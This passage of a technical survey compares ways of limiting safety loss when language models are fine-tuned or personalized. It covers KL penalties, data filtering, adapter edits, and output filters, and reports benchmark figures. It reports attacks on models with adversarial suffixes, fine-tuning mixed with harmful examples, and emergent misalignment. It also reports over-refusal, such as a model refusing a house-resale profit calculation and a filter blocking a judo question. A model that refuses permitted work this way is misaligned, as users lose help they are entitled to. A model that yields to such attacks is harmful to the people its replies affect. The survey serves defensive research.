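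The harmful request is a similar case if the reward depends only on whether the model complies. With n = 16, the chance that at least one draw complies is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 14.9 percent, and the reward model will then pick a draw that complies. The true KL is 0.27 nats, less than a sixth of what the formula gives. A plot of reward against KL that used the formula would therefore show best-of-n at a much higher KL than its true value.

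Best-of-n also gives a simpler safety guarantee than KL does. The chosen reply can be unsafe only if at least one of the n draws is, so the chance of an unsafe reply is at most n times the reference model's chance. This bound holds for each request separately. It is useful when n is small and the reference model rarely gives unsafe replies. If the reference model already answers a request unsafely 10 percent of the time, the bound at n = 16 is above 100 percent, which is too high to be informative.

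Comparing KL figures across papers also requires knowing which model's replies the researchers averaged over. The definition above uses the adapted model's replies, while forward KL uses the reference model's. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for both. At n = 16, the bound is 12.2 nats for forward KL and 1.835 nats for the KL defined above.

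### Plotting reward against KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this kind of plot well known in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied what happens when a model is pushed hard toward a reward that only approximates what people want. Human judgments were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized the language model against the smaller models' scores.

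As KL grew, the gold reward rose and later fell, even while the score being optimized kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they fitted

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose that formula using results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

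Their reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and in personalization one user may supply only a few dozen. A per-user reward model that starts from one trained on many people should need fewer, but it will still be a rough approximation. Allowing more KL may then make the model fit the user worse, even if it loses no safety.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The gold reward depended only on the model's KL divergence from its starting point, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it also held for per-user adapters, saving copies of the model during one training run would trace much the same reward-KL curve as many runs with different penalties, using much less compute.

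A year later, Rafailov and colleagues used a reward-KL plot to compare training methods. In 22 runs, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and target KLs between 3 and 12 nats for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested the models every 100 training steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL. Both methods pursue the same objective, so their curves would coincide with perfect training. The gap reflects how well each method optimized that objective in these runs.

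Neither plot is a fit-safety frontier. The vertical axis measures the score from a reward model or classifier, not one person's held-out choices. The horizontal axis measures distance from the reference model, which can come from any change in behavior. For example, two models could each have an average KL of 0.01 nats on the earlier example's mix of prompts. The first differs from the reference only on harmful requests and complies with 36 percent of them. The second differs only in its tone on ordinary questions and still complies with only 1 percent of harmful requests. Their safety scores are 0.64 and 0.99. If the first also earned slightly more reward, it would dominate the second on the reward-KL plot despite being less safe.

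Gao and colleagues similarly warned that a tiny, well-aimed change could alter a model's behavior substantially within a small KL budget, while other changes use up KL without affecting the reward. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, and concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare how hard different methods optimize. A researcher with a finished reward-KL sweep can still get a fit-safety frontier from it, without further training, by testing each saved model on held-out choices and harmful requests.

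### Does KL predict what a model loses?

KL could still be a useful warning sign if models that move further usually lose more. The best evidence for this is *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use under many settings, then measured how much the model forgot on unrelated tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. Forward KL on the new task predicted the forgetting without any data from the old tasks, and a fitted curve explained 71 percent of the variation.

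In a smaller experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones and tracked how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. Forward KL explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34 and 58 percent. This is a reason to prefer a limit on KL to a limit on weights like the one Chen and colleagues studied. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would require the least KL and trained a network on those. It forgot less than any other, so in this simple case lowering KL seems to cause the reduction in forgetting.

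*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL and lost performance on other tasks across its models, methods and datasets. A larger KL didn't always mean more forgetting. The estimates used only 100 examples, which may account for some of the difference.

Kaczér and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, which is closer to a loss of safety than forgetting how to code is. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful legal advice, 25.3 percent of its answers to 24 open-ended questions were misaligned. Adding a KL penalty during fine-tuning reduced this to 2.2 percent, with similar drops for the medical and security datasets. They computed the penalty only on the training examples, so limiting how far the model moved on those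 examples also protected its behavior on unrelated questions.

But the penalty made some things much harder to learn. In one test, the model had to do algebra with swapped symbols, where a plus sign might stand for another operation. Ordinary fine-tuning got 30 to 38 percent of these problems right, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty got at most 1 percent. On questions in Faroese, a language the model knew poorly, the penalty did no harm and may have helped. This suggests that a KL penalty would work worst for users who want the opposite of what the reference model does by default, though none of these experiments involved adapting a model to a person.

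Two other studies measured KL on prompts related to safety. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless training examples by how much they threaten refusals. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-risk examples stayed very close to the safety-trained model in KL on harmful requests. This is consistent with KL on harmful requests tracking safety, but the study compared two kinds of training data and did not test how well KL predicts the unsafe share. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared small reasoning models with the models they came from and found that KL could differ by orders of magnitude between models and between types of prompt. A low KL on one type of prompt is therefore weak evidence about KL on another.

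A developer who has some safety examples can avoid this problem by computing the KL on them. SafeGrad, the method in Yi and colleagues' *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), uses the forward KL on safety examples as its safety loss, so the model learns to match all of the reference model's probabilities and not just the wording of one refusal. This gives up the main convenience of a KL penalty, which is that it works without safety data.

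### Weighting the tokens that refusals depend on

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, keep the KL penalty on the training data but concentrate it on certain tokens. They argue that a weak uniform penalty lets the model lose the confidence it had when beginning a refusal, while a strong one restricts every token equally and prevents the model from learning the task.

Their method, PACT, first looks for the tokens that safety training made more likely. It runs harmful requests through the model from before and after safety training, and ranks tokens by the average difference in probability. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide". To check that these tokens matter, Wang and colleagues raised the probability of the top 50 in the model without safety training. Unsafe replies fell from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. Raising the probability of 50 random tokens had almost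 no effect.

During fine-tuning, PACT applies the KL penalty only to such tokens, with more weight on those that showed a larger difference. When a training example contains a harmful reply, the reference model is continuing text that is already unsafe, which weakens its tendency to refuse. PACT therefore adjusts the reference by mixing in the reference model's predictions made without the user's request, mainly near the start of the reply.

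Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news stories by topic, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. They measured safety on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| KL penalty, each row adding to the one above | Accuracy (%) | Unsafe replies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tokens | 89.3 | 73.0 |
| Safety tokens only | 88.5 | 69.0 |
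| More weight on the most important | 89.2 | 51.5 |
| Reference partly without the request | 88.7 | 10.5 |
| Less of that later in the reply | 89.1 | 13.5 |

Choosing and weighting tokens cut unsafe replies from 73 to 51.5 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. The larger drop came from changing the reference, which has little to do with which tokens the penalty covers. Wang and colleagues also report the uniform penalty at only one operating point, so another weight might have done better. They did vary the weight for PACT itself. Unsafe replies fell as the weight rose to 3, and above 5 the penalty began to interfere with learning the task.

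The results without harmful training data are probably more relevant to an ordinary user. In that setting, plain fine-tuning on the same news task gave 8 percent unsafe replies, barely more than the reference model's 7 percent. PACT reduced this to 6 percent, but it also lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 88.6 percent.

### When the reference model is at fault

A KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, including its mistakes. This is easiest to see in training meant to make a model safer. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) noticed that safety-trained models are more confident when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. They used this confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty to protect the model's other abilities. The study did not involve individual users.

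The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, resisted 84.3 percent of attempts to get around its safety training. Training with a KL weight of β = 0.0001 raised this to 99.7 percent, but the gain shrank as the weight increased. The model resisted 99.1 percent of attempts at β = 0.001, 98.3 percent at 0.005, and 93.6 percent at 0.01. The strongest penalty kept the model closest to the starting model, which failed about one time in six, so it kept more of those failures.

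With the weakest penalty, β = 0.0001, scores fell by 5.6 points on a test of general reasoning and by 3.7 points on a coding test. Shen and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to overlearn refusals. General abilities were best at β = 0.005, where the model still resisted nearly all the attacks. A larger β reduced safety in this sweep but increased it in the earlier example of a user whose reward model favors compliance, because the effect depends on whether the reward pushes the model toward safety or away from it.

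A KL budget can prevent personalization from making a model safer, which matters most when the reference model has weak safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen-4B model on arithmetic, and it became much safer. A tight KL budget that covered harmful requests could have ruled out that improvement.

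## Thresholds and adjustments made without retraining

KL penalties and safety losses act during training, so changing their settings usually requires another training run. Thresholds can act at other stages. A data filter removes training examples that score as unsafe, an adapter edit changes the weights after training, and an output filter blocks replies that score as unsafe.

Data filters, adapter edits and output filters differ greatly in how much training and testing they need. In the earlier example of eight settings for each of 100 users, a data filter needs 800 training runs, because each threshold leaves a different dataset. An adapter edit needs 100 training runs and 800 rounds of testing, because each setting changes what the model writes. An output filter needs only 100 training runs and 100 rounds of testing, because the developer can save the replies and their scores once, then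 work out which replies each threshold would have blocked.

### Filtering the training data

To sweep a data filter, a researcher scores every training example for risk, removes the examples that score above a threshold, trains an adapter on the rest and tests it. The researcher can reuse the scores at the next threshold but must train and test a new adapter.

A language model can produce the scores by judging how harmful each example looks, but this misses harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) instead scored each example by how closely its gradient resembles those of unsafe replies.

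They compared the two filters on Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 general instruction examples that isn't tied to individual users. After removing different fractions of it, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on the rest and attacked the model with harmful requests, each followed by a string of text optimized to make it comply. These are the averages over three training runs:

| Data removed | Successful attacks, judge filter (%) | Successful attacks, gradient filter (%) |
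| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

Both filters helped at first and then made the model less safe. Reddy and colleagues suggest that each filter eventually runs out of harmful examples and starts removing data that supports safety. The removed data fits this explanation. At 20 percent, both filters discarded roughly a third or more of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two datasets built around harmful requests, and one example the gradient filter removed was a plain refusal. Reddy and colleagues report attack results at every fraction but usefulness only at 20 percent, where most scores stayed close to the unfiltered model's, so the sweep covers only half of the trade-off.

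The judge filter also had few usable thresholds. It gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, which allow at most five cutoffs, so removing exactly 20 percent meant choosing among examples with the same score. It removed between 15.4 and 15.7 percent of seven sources, including mathematics, code and tables. Reddy and colleagues think the judge responded only to surface content, but choosing randomly among tied examples would also produce such similar rates. In that case, much of what it removed at 20 percent was a random sample, which would help explain why it had stopped working.

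Even with finer scores, small changes in a threshold can have large effects. In *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026), which concerns noisy data rather than safety, a slight increase in one threshold removed over 70 percent of the tokens. The researchers instead varied the percentage removed, which gives more even steps. But the same percentage can have different effects on different models. *DataShield* removed the riskiest 20 percent of two instruction datasets. One of them, Alpaca, had little effect on Llama 3's safety when unfiltered but severely damaged Qwen2.5's, so filtering had much more safety to recover in Qwen2.5.

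A developer who needs only one acceptable model can search for a threshold. In *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the developer first fine-tunes on all of a customer's data and stops if the model passes a safety test. Otherwise, the developer scores the examples by their gradients, estimates a threshold from the distribution of scores, removes the examples above it, and retrains on the rest. The developer then lowers the threshold if the new model is still unsafe, or raises it if the model is safe but no longer useful enough. The first threshold worked in almost all the experiments, which used tasks such as summarizing dialogues, but even then the customer's job needed two training runs instead of one.

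Filtering offers fewer choices when the data comes from a single user. If the filter removes the riskiest examples first, a user with 40 examples has at most 40 nonempty filtered datasets. Each removal also discards some evidence about the user, and the examples with the highest risk scores may well be the ones that show what is unusual about their taste.

### Shrinking or projecting a trained adapter

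The simplest adapter edit multiplies all the added weights by a number α between 0, which switches the adapter off, and 1, which applies it in full. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) limited how much trained models got worse on tasks by choosing α from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For each of 24 models, the researchers made a cautious estimate of the damage at each α on a separate calibration set, then chose the largest α for which the estimates at that value and every smaller one were at most 10 percent. The full adapter passed for 17 models, six needed α = 0.75, and one needed 0.5. Choosing α for each model beat a fixed α of 0.75 by an average of only 0.38 points, which could be chance. The same procedure would work with harmful requests as the calibration set, though this experiment didn't measure safety.

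A single multiplier shrinks useful and harmful changes alike. SafeLoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Safe LoRA*, tries to tell them apart. For each weight matrix that the adapter changes, which the method calls a layer, it takes these steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained model, as AsFT does, to get the difference V.
2. Build a matrix C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying the adapter's update ΔW by C keeps mainly the part that lies along directions in which V is large.
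3. Compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer's update has length 0.3 along the safety-related directions and 0.4 at right angles to them. Its total length is 0.5, and an exact projection onto those directions would have a similarity of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 with the original. At τ = 0.5 the layer keeps its whole update. At τ = 0.7 it loses the 0.4 entirely. (SafeLoRA's C is a fast approximation to a projection, so it also rescales the part it keeps.)

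Each layer is either edited or left alone, so the curve has a limited number of points. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) count 64 layers for their Llama models and 56 for their Qwen models, so sweeping the threshold τ can produce at most 65 or 57 different adapters. They swept τ from 0.1 to 1.0 on task adapters and found that editing more layers made the models safer but less accurate.

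The best threshold depends on the model. When Hsu and colleagues trained models to summarize dialogues, with some harmful examples mixed in, editing about 11 percent of the layers gave a good balance for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35 percent. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) criticizes SafeLoRA for depending on such settings and for being unusable without access to the base model. The first problem is less serious for someone drawing a frontier, who will try many settings anyway. Sweeping the number of edited layers, starting with the least similar, also avoids testing values of τ that change nothing.

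SafeMERGE applies the same similarity test but edits the layers differently. It trains a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe replies, then replaces each layer that fails the test with a weighted average of the two adapters. A developer can vary both the threshold τ and the weight without retraining either adapter. Djuhera and colleagues found the best balance with τ between about 0.6 and 0.8 and the task adapter's weight between 0.6 and 0.9. Merging as few as eight layers made the models much safer.

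They also tried choosing layers by Euclidean distance, which depends on the size of an update as well as its direction. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on school arithmetic, this gave 42.1 percent accuracy, and 17.4 percent of replies to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 78.5 percent and 8.8 percent for cosine similarity. The choice of metric can thus matter more than the exact threshold.

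### CSULoRA's graded version

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replace the yes-or-no decision with gradual shrinking. They use V to find safety-related directions for both the inputs and the outputs of each weight matrix. They split each update into four parts, which lie in the safety-related directions for both input and output, for input only, for output only, or for neither. The part that lies in both stays unchanged. The method multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where

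λ = energy of that part / (energy of the unchanged part + 0.05 × total energy),

and energy means squared length. This rule minimizes the squared change to the update plus a penalty of λ times the remaining energy in each shrunken part. Finally, the method compresses the result to the adapter's original size.

In the invented example, we can treat the 0.4 as a single part to be shrunk. Its energy is 0.16, the unchanged part's is 0.09, and the total is 0.25, so λ = 0.16/0.1025 ≈ 1.56. This shrinks the 0.4 to about 0.16, whereas SafeLoRA would either keep it all or remove it all. Since λ can't exceed 20, at least 1/21 of each part remains.

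Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions, mixed with 1,000 unsafe examples. No individual users were involved.

| Version | Instructions followed (%) | Harmful requests not refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reference | 73.57 | 2.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | 82.96 | 60.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B, reference | 76.50 | 2.50 |
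| Gemma-3-4B, LoRA | 84.42 | 48.85 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CSULoRA | 85.78 | 1.35 |

On Llama, the edit removed almost all the damage to safety and kept about three-fifths of the gain in instruction-following. On Gemma, it improved both measures. The drop from LoRA's unsafe share is far too large to be noise, but the apparent improvement over the reference models could be. The Llama figures are 9 and 14 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, the test set. The test also checked only for refusal wording, so it couldn't distinguish harmful help from a useless answer.

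CSULoRA has no threshold to tune, which makes it convenient to deploy but leaves only one operating point per adapter. Multiplying every λ by a common factor, and varying that factor, would give a curve. A factor of 0 would leave the LoRA adapter as it was, and a very large factor would remove everything except the part the method leaves unchanged. The published results don't vary λ this way, so they can't show how CSULoRA compares with other methods at other levels of safety.

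SafeLoRA and CSULoRA both assume that V represents safety, but the training that turns a base model into a chat model also teaches it to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their safety-related directions may be incomplete or mixed with other learning. If a user wants a style quite unlike the chat model's, the edit could remove the personalization along with the harm.

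Editing weights can also remove most of an adapted model's accuracy on a task. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested SafeDelta, a competing method that keeps selected parts of the change made by fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut successful attacks from 9.28 to 4.55 percent, but accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 12.12 to 1.18 percent. They report SafeDelta at only one setting. Their own method freezes a chosen fraction of the weights during training, so each value needs a new run. Across five runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with fractions from 1 to 20 percent, successful attacks stayed between 5.6 and 6.9 percent and arithmetic accuracy between 38.4 and 39.9 percent.

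### Filtering the replies

An output filter leaves the adapter alone. A classifier scores each reply for harm, and the system blocks those at or above the threshold. Here is an invented example. An adapted model answers 10 percent of harmful requests unsafely and gives replies the user prefers 70 percent of the time on ordinary questions. One threshold catches 80 percent of unsafe replies and blocks 1 percent of good ones. A stricter threshold catches 95 percent and blocks 6 percent. If a blocked reply never counts as preferred, the results are

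first threshold: 10% × 0.20 = 2% unsafe, 70% × 0.99 = 69.3% preferred

stricter threshold: 10% × 0.05 = 0.5% unsafe, 70% × 0.94 = 65.8% preferred.

The first threshold lowers the share of unsafe replies by 8 points and fit by 0.7 points. Moving to the stricter threshold lowers unsafe replies by another 1.5 points and fit by another 3.5. Fit here must be measured as the share of replies the user prefers, because the filter doesn't affect how well the model ranks pairs of replies.

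A classifier makes two kinds of error. It misses some unsafe replies, and it raises false alarms on good ones. For this model,

fit = 0.70 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

safety = 1 − 0.10 × miss rate.

The curve of fit against safety is therefore the classifier's curve of false alarms against misses, flipped and rescaled. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve, while a better classifier moves the whole curve outward. A filter that blocked replies at random would give a straight line from the unfiltered model, with fit 0.70 and safety 0.90, to a system that blocks everything, with fit 0 and safety 1. No threshold can raise fit above 0.70. The system could lose less fit by replacing a blocked reply with the reference model's answer, which the user might still like.

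Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured such a curve on a small Qwen model that had not been adapted to any user. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question, to score 720 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Their main filter blocked requests before the model answered, but sweeping its threshold works the same way. They saved the model's replies and Jev's scores once, then used them to reconstruct the results at every threshold.

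| Filter | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.2 | 1.2 |
| Block scores of 0.765 or more | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Block scores of 0.50 or more | 2.4 | 10.8 |

As in the invented example, most of the protection required few extra refusals, and the last part required more. The threshold of 0.765 cut the share of harmful requests answered by 68.6 percentage points and raised refusals of harmless requests by 2.8 points. Lowering it to 0.50 cut the share answered by only 2.2 points more and caused another 6.8 percent of harmless requests to be refused. Some answers to harmful requests were safe. A manual check of 40 such answers from the unfiltered model found six.

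They also tested a version that reviewed the model's replies when a request's score fell in a middle range. The review blocked 13 of 79 replies, and six of those 13 were safe. Jev received only the reply, without the question that might have explained it.

### Uneven errors and the model behind the filter

The same threshold can perform very differently on different sets of requests. At 0.50, the filter let the model answer 0.4 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 7.5 percent of those in XSTest, whose harmful requests got lower scores on average. A threshold chosen on one sample may also miss its target on another. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose a threshold that refused at most 10 percent of harmless requests in part of their data, it refused 14 percent in the rest. That part held only about 100 harmless requests, so some of the gap could be chance.

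For personalization, the more serious problem is that false alarms mostly affect certain users. The filter blocked a question about choking an opponent in judo, and the review of replies blocked an answer about staging a massacre for a television show. Suppose one user in 50 writes crime fiction, and the filter blocks 25 percent of that user's good replies but only 0.5 percent of everyone else's. The average false-alarm rate is still about 1 percent, as in the invented example, and average fit is still about 69.3 percent, but the crime writer's fit falls from 70 to 52.5 percent. Neither an average over users nor a test set without crime writers would show this drop.

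An output filter also leaves the underlying model as unsafe as before. In the invented example, the adapted model still writes unsafe replies to 10 percent of harmful requests, and the user is protected only while the filter runs and recognizes them. If a company lets users download their adapters, the download doesn't include the filter, whereas the effects of a data filter or an adapter edit remain in the weights. An attacker can also look for wording that the classifier misses, so the miss rate on an ordinary test set underestimates how often it will miss unsafe replies under attack. A filtered system and an unfiltered adapter plotted at the same safety score of 0.98 therefore carry different risks.

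## Sweeps applied to individual users

An output filter can reduce fit far more for a crime writer than for other users. To learn how common such differences are, researchers would have to sweep a constraint separately for many users and measure both fit and safety at every setting. The main studies of personalized models have not done this. Most compare a model before and after personalization, which gives only two operating points. A few vary a factor in steps, but they measure only safety or measure another quantity instead of fit.

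### The personalization tax

Dong and colleagues use the term "personalization tax" for the safety and general ability that a model loses when it adapts to individuals. They used three datasets to compare eight methods of predicting users' choices. The users in P-SOUPS are artificial and disagree by design, for instance about how much expertise a reply should assume. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for the users. TL;DR contains five real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

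To measure the tax, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on users' choices. The safety test presents pairs of replies and counts how often the model gives the better one, such as a refusal of a harmful request, the higher score. They published these results for only three of the methods, including one model per user and one model for everyone:

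| Dataset | Reward model | Accuracy on users' choices | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-SOUPS | Before fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| P-SOUPS | One per user | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| P-SOUPS | One for everyone | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Personal-LLM | Before fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Personal-LLM | One per user | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Personal-LLM | One for everyone | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
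| TL;DR | Before fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| TL;DR | One per user | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| TL;DR | One for everyone | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

For per-user models, each dataset gives one pair of results, from before and after personalization. On P-SOUPS, accuracy rose by 15 points and safety fell by 10. On TL;DR, almost nothing changed, probably because the five people mostly agreed, which left little to personalize.

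Dong and colleagues report losses of up to 20 percent on safety and reasoning tests. The per-user models in the table lost less safety, with a worst score of 0.82, 11 percent below the starting value, but they lost 20 points on a separate test of ordinary chat. Models not specific to one user had the biggest safety losses. On all three datasets, the per-user models scored higher on both accuracy and safety than the model trained on everyone's choices.

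"Personalization tax" is a slightly misleading name, because much of the loss seems to come from further training on choices that have little to do with safety, whether or not the resulting model is personalized. Contradictory data may make the loss worse, since P-SOUPS users want opposite things and a shared model can't satisfy them all. Dong and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, but they measured only accuracy at each amount. They didn't test replies, so all of these figures describe reward models.

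### Telling the model more about the user

Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, produced a curve with two measured axes, safety and accuracy. They put a description of the user in the prompt and varied the number of traits in it from 2 to 10. A short description might be "a straight, able-bodied person", while a long one added a name, country, religion, profession and other traits. They tested 100 such users. As the number of traits grew, safety on harmful questions gradually rose while accuracy on school-level knowledge questions gradually fell.

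The second axis measures general ability rather than per-user fit, because the right answer to a history question doesn't depend on who asks. One possible explanation for the curve is that personal details make the model refuse more requests of every kind. In one of the paper's examples, a model that knew the user was Muslim refused to calculate the profit from renovating and reselling a house, on the grounds that this was illegal. Refusals like that lower accuracy, and the same caution would raise the safety score.

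The wording of the prompt can also affect safety. When Vijjini and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1 8B to tailor its replies to the user's background, the model scored 85 percent on safety for users described as Caucasian and 62 percent for those described as Hispanic.

PS-Bench, the January 2026 benchmark behind the memory experiments of Guo and colleagues, points in the opposite direction. It compares five systems for storing and retrieving a user's past conversations. The figures below are the percentages of harmful requests that received harmful replies, averaged over ten fictional users:

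| Model | No memory | Mem0 | A-Mem | LDAgent | MemOS | MemU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 27.1 | 24.5 | 28.6 | 28.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 15.3 | 18.5 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 30.9 | 26.2 | 28.7 |

Every memory system made every model less safe. The smallest increase was 3.7 points (a relative rise of 15.8 percent), for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, and the largest was 21.9 points (243.7 percent), for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent. Guo and colleagues argue that detailed memories reduce safety more than abstract ones. Mem0, which stores fairly abstract notes, was the safest system for four of the five models, but the least safe system varied by model.

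The results above are before-and-after pairs, but Guo and colleagues also ran a sweep, using GPT-4o-mini with MemOS and retrieving 1, 3, 5 or 10 memories for each request. Harmful replies rose from 23.1 percent with no memories to 26.4, 28.7, 29.4 and 31.9 percent. They didn't measure fit at each setting, so we can't tell whether going from five memories to ten improved it enough to justify the 2.5-point rise in harmful replies.

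They measured both fit and safety only when they tested a remedy, which warns the model when a memory might make a harmful request look legitimate. They measured fit by how well the system answered questions about a user's past conversations. With MemOS, the remedy cut harmful replies from 28.7 to 19.6 percent and slightly raised the fit score, from 44.2 to 44.9, so the new operating point dominates the old one. With A-Mem, harmful replies fell from 29.7 to 24.1 percent, but the fit score dropped from 30.0 to 24.4 in one of the paper's tables and to 21.2 in another.

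It is unclear why extra traits made models safer while extra memories made them less safe, because the studies used different models and prompts. A list of demographic labels may also make a model more cautious, whereas a friendly conversation history provides innocent explanations for a request.

### When personalization makes advice safer

Some questions are dangerous only for certain people. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduced PENGUIN, a benchmark that tests for this with 14,000 scenarios about matters such as health, money and relationships. In one, a 23-year-old with anxiety asks whether to leave a partner of five years. Each model answers once with only the question and once with a user profile added, which can include details such as age, job and mental health. Adding the profile raised the average safety score across six models from 2.8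 to 4.0 out of 5, an increase of 43.2 percent.

Fit and safety therefore need not conflict, though PENGUIN may overstate how compatible they are. Its safety score combines sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the reply suits the user's circumstances. The last is close to per-user fit, so a model can raise its safety score by using the user's profile. PENGUIN also tests whether advice might harm the person asking, while PS-Bench tests whether the model helps with harmful acts. The same profile could improve a model's score on PENGUIN and worsen it on PS-Bench.

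Other before-and-after comparisons are consistent with PENGUIN. *CASTLE* (2026) found that adding student profiles raised average safety scores in all six models it reports. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) found the same for user backgrounds in eight models that read both images and text.

It is less clear how much a user would have to disclose. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that knew nothing about the user rated the advice 5 out of 7 for safety. When the judge saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the rating for the same advice fell to 3. Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five facts about the user to the question, but even the most relevant facts didn't fully close the gap.

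The usual measure of retained safety is a fixed set of harmful requests, judged without reference to the user, so it can't detect advice that is safe for most people but dangerous for a particular user. Luo and colleagues make a similar criticism of safety testing in general.

Such a test also misses subtler problems. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. GPT-5.4 mentioned 35 percent of the options that would have been useful to the user when it had both, compared with 87 percent when it had neither. Most of the models also agreed with users much more readily when given a profile. The paper plots these risks against people's ratings of usefulness, but its four conditions are not settings of a single control parameter.

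*LUNAR* (2026) draws a Pareto frontier between personalization and privacy, rather than retained safety. Each point is a different model, and four of them, including Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini Flash, form the frontier. This helps someone choose between models, but a developer can't use it to predict what would happen if one of those models had a tighter constraint.

### How many users' curves become one

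If researchers did have a curve for every user, they would still need to combine them. Suppose two users each have one model trained under a weak constraint and another under a strong one. With invented numbers, in percentage points relative to the reference model:

| | Weak constraint | Strong constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 | Fit gain 10, safety loss 1 | Fit gain 4, safety loss 0 |
| User 2 | Fit gain 3, safety loss 8 | Fit gain 2, safety loss 1 |

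There are four ways to assign the settings:

| Assignment | Average fit gain | Average safety loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak for both | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Strong for both | 3 | 0.5 |
| Weak for user 1, strong for user 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Strong for user 1, weak for user 2 | 3.5 | 4 |

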